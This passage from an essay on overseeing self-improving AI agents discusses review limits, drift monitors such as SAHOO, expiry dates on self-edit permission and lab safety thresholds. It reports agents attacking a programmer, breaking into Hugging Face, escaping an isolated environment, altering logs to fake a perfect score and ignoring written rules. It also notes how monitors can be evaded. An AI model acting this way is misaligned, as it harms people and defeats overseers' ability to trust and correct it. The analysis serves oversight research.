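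The apparent motive also does not explain why these models were willing to go so far. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

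### Why these cases don't give a rate

If Shambaugh is right that nobody directed Rathbun's attack, it shows that an agent with an open-ended goal and an editable self-description can harm a stranger. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious harm while working on a finite task.

Neither case shows how often this happens. Rathbun worked in public, and its target was a programmer who investigated the attack and wrote about it. If an agent at home gradually starts giving its operator worse advice, the operator may not notice, and there may be no public record. Even a laboratory can miss a dramatic incident for a while. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

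Counting reported incidents wouldn't settle which kind of goal is riskier either. Suppose newspapers reported 40 serious incidents among four million task agents and 10 among 100,000 agents with standing goals. The rates would be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so task agents would have caused more incidents in total, but an agent with a standing goal would be ten times as likely to cause one. If each agent with a standing goal also ran for 20 times as long, its rate per hour would be half that of a task agent. Nobody can do this calculation for real agents without knowing how many are running, for how long, and how many incidents go unreported.

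The two cases also can't show whether the kind of goal caused the harm, because too much else differed. In one, a single agent whose operator had told it not to ask for guidance wrote about a person. In the other, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents for their ability to hack.

### Who runs AI research in the laboratories

AI companies use agents to help develop the models that will replace those agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the figure will be too high if those models rate Claude generously. People supervised the work, and an outside assessment by METR in October also found that people were still in control.

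OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct this work and still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

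A single agent's work looks like Drexler's series of finite jobs, but the laboratory as a whole, including its people and models, looks more like a standing self-improver. It can use its results to improve its own research methods.

How much the laboratory depends on people would be clear if all the staff took a month's holiday. The agents would finish their current jobs and stop if people chose every new project and decided which results to adopt, but they would continue the research if models made those decisions.

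The share of work that AI leads isn't enough to tell which of these would happen. Suppose an improvement to model training takes ten equal steps, starting with the choice of a project and ending with the decision to adopt the result. Models could do the eight steps in between, which is 80% of the work, and still start nothing new during the holiday. If they did only the first and last steps, they would do 20% of the work but decide what the laboratory works on and which results it adopts.

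People can also lose control of these decisions while still formally making them. If a model proposes 20 projects and a busy manager approves all of them, the model has effectively set the research priorities. A laboratory could measure this by recording how often people reject or substantially change models' proposals, which the 26% figure doesn't show.

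## How oversight of self-edits differs from oversight of tasks

The programmer with the failing invoice test had little to oversee. They could read the request before the agent started, check the changed lines afterwards and undo them if the totals were still wrong. When the same programmer tells the agent to keep improving itself, they approve changes to the agent that nobody has thought of yet, and the agent will be different by the time it makes them.

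National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most rules for governing AI assume a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. An overseer can do most of this before and after a task agent's job, but has to keep doing it for as long as a standing self-improver runs.

### What the overseer has to decide

| Decision | Task agent | Standing self-improver |
|---|---|---|
| What to authorise | One goal, with the files and tools it needs | A kind of change, before anyone knows which changes the agent will propose |
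| What counts as finished | The test passes or time runs out | Nothing, unless the overseer sets a date or a number of edits |
| What to inspect | The product, such as a changed function | The product and the agent that will make all later products |
| When approval lapses | At the end of the job | At the next self-edit that matters |
| What to undo | The product, and any tools or notes left over | The edit, whatever the agent built on it and whatever it did in the meantime |

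Inspection changes more than any other part of oversight. When an agent repairs an invoice function, a reviewer can compare the function's output with the correct totals. A self-edit is harder to check because its effects depend on jobs the agent hasn't received yet. For example, an agent might add the line "run the tests before submitting" to its own instructions. The line is short and looks like an obvious improvement, but if a later project has tests that write to a live customer database, following it will do damage. To object, a reviewer would have had to anticipate that project.

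For oversight purposes, a task agent that keeps its memory between jobs is partly like a self-improving agent, because each job can leave a lasting change that nobody approved.

It is also less clear who is responsible for an agent with no end date. *National Law Review* suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. For a one-hour repair, the obvious supervisor is whoever asked for it. A standing self-improver may still be running after the person who started it has changed jobs.

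### Why approval of one version doesn't cover the next

Suppose an overseer thoroughly tests and approves version 12 of an agent, and version 13 differs by one edit. Nearly all of the test results probably still apply if the edit corrects a date in a note, but few may still apply if it rewrites the self-description file. To tell how many still apply, the overseer has to work out what the edit affects, which is much of the work of a new review.

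An edit to the improvement mechanism can also make the agent's past edits a less reliable guide to its future ones. Suppose the agent has made 200 edits and reviewers found two of them harmful. The overseer has some reason to expect that about 1% of future edits will be harmful, and might decide to check only a sample. If the agent then replaces the procedure it uses to devise edits, the 1% estimate may no longer hold, because it is based on edits devised by the old procedure.

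To rebuild that confidence, the overseer needs a track record for the new procedure. If 1% of its edits were harmful, 300 harmless edits in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so such a run would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Reaching 300 edits takes six days at 50 edits a day and ten months at one a day. If the agent revises the procedure again before then, the count starts over.

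Pu and colleagues likewise conclude that a change to the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks, and that people should reassess the safeguards as well as the agent. If the agent can also change how it is audited and rolled back, its later edits may weaken oversight.

The standard of improvement may change too. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain notes that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, later versions could differ greatly from the first. He thinks this also shows how hard it would be to get such a process going.

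### Changes that leave the model alone

An overseer needs some event to trigger a new review. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that retraining, a natural choice, isn't enough. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.) According to the paper, current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between assessments.

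Their argument starts with a quality score V that can't exceed 1. An agent revises a draft z₀ repeatedly, and each round t raises the expected score by at least ηₜ. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

If the first draft scores 0.60 out of 1, the agent has 0.40 left to gain. It could gain 0.01 per round for at most 40 rounds, so over an endless series of rounds the gains must shrink towards zero. The same is true of any measure with a maximum, because a score that rose by at least some fixed amount every round would eventually exceed it.

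To apply this to an agent with frozen weights, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can make, and that the weights set a limit no scaffold can raise. As an example of a scaffold change, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. If both assumptions hold, the agent's progress must eventually level off, but it needn't be slow or steady before then.

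The proof leaves both assumptions unproved, and the second comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also doesn't show how high the ceiling is, so an overseer can't tell whether an agent is near it. A proposed experiment, not yet run, would hold the model fixed, add scaffold features one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many problems the agent can solve at all.

In their data, present coding agents do level off. Across 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools show the same pattern, so the decline may have nothing to do with a fixed set of possible changes.

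The cap on the score also means that a flattening curve is weak evidence that an agent has stopped improving. An agent that has gone from solving 60 to 98 problems out of 100 has almost no room left on that test, but it may still be gaining abilities that the test doesn't measure.

The proof concerns quality, not safety, and earlier experiments are better evidence that scaffolds should be audited. Without any change to their weights, the Darwin Gödel Machine became a much better programmer and Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse malicious requests. An overseer who reviewed agents only after retraining would not have reviewed either change.

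Reviewing every scaffold change would produce many false alarms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can keep expanding its scaffold and still level off.

### Forty small losses

Suppose an agent starts with a safety score of 90 out of 100, and a rule allows each edit to lower the previous version's score by at most 1 point. The agent makes 40 edits that each lower the score by half a point.

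| Edit | Safety score | Loss since previous version | Loss since original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 70.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 |

All 40 edits pass when the limit applies to the loss from each edit, but together they lower the agent's score by 20 points. If the same limit applies to the total loss since the original version, the third edit fails.

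The fixed baseline can also block useful edits. If each edit would have let the agent solve one more coding problem, the overseer gives up 38 of the 40 gains. The overseer may decide that some of those gains are worth a lower safety score and set a new baseline, but they would do so knowing the total loss. Under the original rule, the score falls 20 points without anyone deciding to accept that loss.

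Random variation makes a tight limit harder to use. Suppose an edit has no effect on safety, and the overseer tests it on 400 fresh questions. About a quarter of the time, the measured score will fall more than a point below 90 and the rule will reject the edit. With 3,600 questions, this will happen about 2% of the time. An overseer who can't run such a large test has to allow a bigger loss or reject many harmless edits.

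### SAHOO, a monitor with a fixed baseline

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested a monitor that compares each new answer with the original model's answer to the same problem. Its drift index combines four differences, each measured on its own scale:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" compares the spread of recent answers with that of the original ones, and "structure" covers features such as length and layout. The researchers fitted the weights using 18 practice problems, for which people had labelled the answers that had drifted substantially. The resulting threshold was 0.44.

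The system also checks explicit constraints, such as writing valid code and not inventing facts, and estimates the risk that quality will decline again. It should stop if either drift or this risk passes its threshold, if an answer breaks every constraint, or if quality stops changing. Otherwise it stops after 20 cycles. Sahoo and colleagues tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 problems, 63 of each kind.

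| Problems | Quality before and after | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Just over half of the broken constraints were fabrications. The model improved least, and broke the most constraints, on problems where a program can't easily check the answer. This raises doubts about using such a monitor on an agent's caution or honesty, which are also hard to check with a program.

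The experiment differs from self-editing. In each cycle, the system gives the model feedback on what was wrong with its last answer and prompts it for a better one. This improves the answer to one problem without changing the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would catch drift in an agent that carries its edits into new tasks.

Sahoo and colleagues also didn't run the model without the safeguards. They expect it would have drifted more, but without that comparison nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. It's also unclear how often the stopping rules took effect. They report 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 problems, although most problems should have stopped earlier. They give the share of problems that settled within the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

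The index measures change, whether good or bad, so correcting a wrong first answer counts as drift. Doubling every structural feature adds 0.21, almost half the threshold, even when the meaning stays the same. Changing "always ask before deleting files" to "never ask before deleting files" might add very little. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can't reveal a fault that was already in the baseline and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

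They recommend keeping a copy of every version, limiting runs to perhaps five to seven cycles, and having people check the most important changes. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it.

### The time it takes to look

If an agent makes 50 self-edits a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours. A reviewer can get through 24 in an eight-hour day. To cover all 50, they would have to spend less than ten minutes on each. If they instead review 24 at random and one of the 50 is harmful, they will miss it slightly more than half the time.

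Fifty repair jobs a day would take as long to review as fifty self-edits, but a reviewer can leave one repair unapproved while the others go ahead. Each self-edit builds on the one before, so if edit 10 is waiting for review, the agent must either stop or build edit 11 on unchecked work. An agent that waits for one reviewer makes 24 edits a day, about half as many as it would without waiting.

Reviewing every edit individually may still miss harmful combinations, such as one edit that moves the backups into a temporary folder and another that then empties it. Fifty edits form 1,225 pairs, and nobody will review them all. Testing the combined result of a day's edits is more practical, though it finds only the problems the test covers.

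In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers become "rubber stamps" when they can't check agents' work in time. He thinks a better measure of human oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. If an agent makes 50 edits a day and engineers take three days to notice a problem, the agent will have made about 150 more edits on top of it by then.

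Other models could do some of the reviewing, but several copies of one model may not be much better than one. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 coding problems to 30 agents from the same model family, a majority failed on 23 of them, and there were some that no agent solved. These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, and the researchers didn't test models from different companies. Still, an overseer who relies on reviewers' votes should find out whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

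### Other safeguards and their costs

An evaluator that the agent can't edit is the safeguard with the most experimental support. The protection has to cover the data as well as the test, since agent 114 got a perfect score by altering the logs. The drawbacks are that the agent can't fix a bad test and that the test will reject some good edits, as the acceptance tests in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* did.

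Limits on what the agent may edit can reduce performance much more. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, agents with a frozen improvement procedure fell far behind those that could edit theirs. But a system that people had adapted by hand came close to the self-editing agents, so an operator may recover much of the loss through similar manual work.

File permissions are safer than written instructions for enforcing limits on self-edits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a coding agent that twice pushed code to a shared project despite a rule in capital letters. An operator could make the evaluator, logs, permissions and rollback program read-only for the agent and still let it edit its notes and tools.

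Keeping an agent's earlier versions may take few resources and can even help, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but reverting to one has larger drawbacks. If the agent makes 50 edits a day, returning to last week's version discards 350 edits, most of them probably useful. Restoring only the self-description file may leave the replaced version's influence in the agent's memory.

Staged approval means giving a new version a little authority at first and more as evidence builds up. A coding agent's successor might work on copies of old projects for a day, then on new projects with a person approving each change, and only then alone. The old version can keep doing the ordinary work in the meantime, so the main drawback is the delay before the new version takes over. Staging won't catch a fault that appears only after long use, such as the refund agent's collapse after round 50.

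An operator can turn a standing goal of self-improvement into a series of finite ones by setting a limit, such as 20 edits or one week, whichever comes first. The agent stops at the limit unless somebody renews its permission. The overseer then tests the agent against the original baseline and reads the combined changes, which may be shorter than 20 separate edits if some edits replaced others.

If the agent edits for four days and is assessed on the fifth, the operator gives up 20% of the agent's editing time. No experiment has tested expiry dates on permission to self-edit. The error arithmetic gives some reason to expect them to help, because the agent makes fewer edits between full checks, but only if the overseer reverses the damage found at each check. If the overseer renews permission without checking, the agent can keep editing itself indefinitely, as it could without expiry dates.

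Expiry dates also don't remove an agent's incentive to prepare a trick during its current term. Short-horizon training weakens that incentive, and an operator could use it alongside expiry dates.

### Measuring one system in three ways

To judge any of these safeguards, an overseer needs to know whether the agent actually improved, whether it still followed its constraints, and whether people could still correct it. Pu and colleagues examined which of these questions existing studies answer. They found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement mechanism focus on gains in ability, and that few also assess both constraints and human intervention.

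Results from separate systems can't be combined to show that one agent has every property tested. Suppose one study finds that an agent doubles its score, another that a different agent keeps refusing harmful requests, and a third that people can roll back yet another agent. The agent that doubled its score might have stopped refusing harmful requests, or its memory might have become impossible to clean.

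Pu and colleagues therefore distinguish studies that cover several of these subjects from studies that measure them in the same versions of one evolving system. To test a new improvement mechanism, they recommend paired continuations, in which two copies start from the same version with the same budget, one keeping the old mechanism and the other using the new one. If researchers also measured refusals and tried a rollback at several points in each run, they could see whether refusals or rollback got worse as the system's ability improved.

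### Where institutions draw the line

AI companies' safety policies mostly concern what a model can do for AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk that people might misuse models that speed up AI progress, which could lead to the unsafe development or spread of other powerful models. This description doesn't depend on whether an agent has a standing goal.

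Anthropic's policy uses the speed of research as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it in the July 2026 version. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power.

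Measuring this acceleration is difficult. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which leaves it unclear whether the rate has passed the threshold of 2. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

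*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. An overseer of a self-editing agent faces the same situation when the current version passes every test but the process that produces new versions is speeding up.

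A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the catastrophic risk it poses is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has also introduced staged approval for its whole laboratory. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research on future ones, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

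Suppose a laboratory takes 60 days to build each model and needs the newest one to start the next. It builds about six models a year. A 14-day wait between models would reduce that to about five, and a 60- to 90-day wait to two or three. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models can continue the research during the wait.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and therefore which work is exempt. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries that the proposed law would give a regulator great power without anyone to oversee the regulator.

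OpenAI has imposed some of its limits after incidents. Cybernews reports that the company quarantined the weights of the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in and delayed related training runs. It then paused frontier reinforcement learning in September after an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The same month, it proposed safety cases for training, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an agent that edits itself, the safety case would have to cover the edits the agent might make, or people would have to revise it after each important edit.

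Some people think the concern has gone too far. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development but warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. It also reports critics' doubts about METR's findings, including the objection that spending on computing power has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but the redactions make this hard for outsiders to check.

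The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement needs closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

Thresholds based on research speed wouldn't apply to an agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on a rented model and could edit its own instructions but did nothing to speed up AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* may apply more widely, because it aims to develop monitoring for systems that can modify their own behaviour. That would include a personal assistant that rewrites its self-description file.
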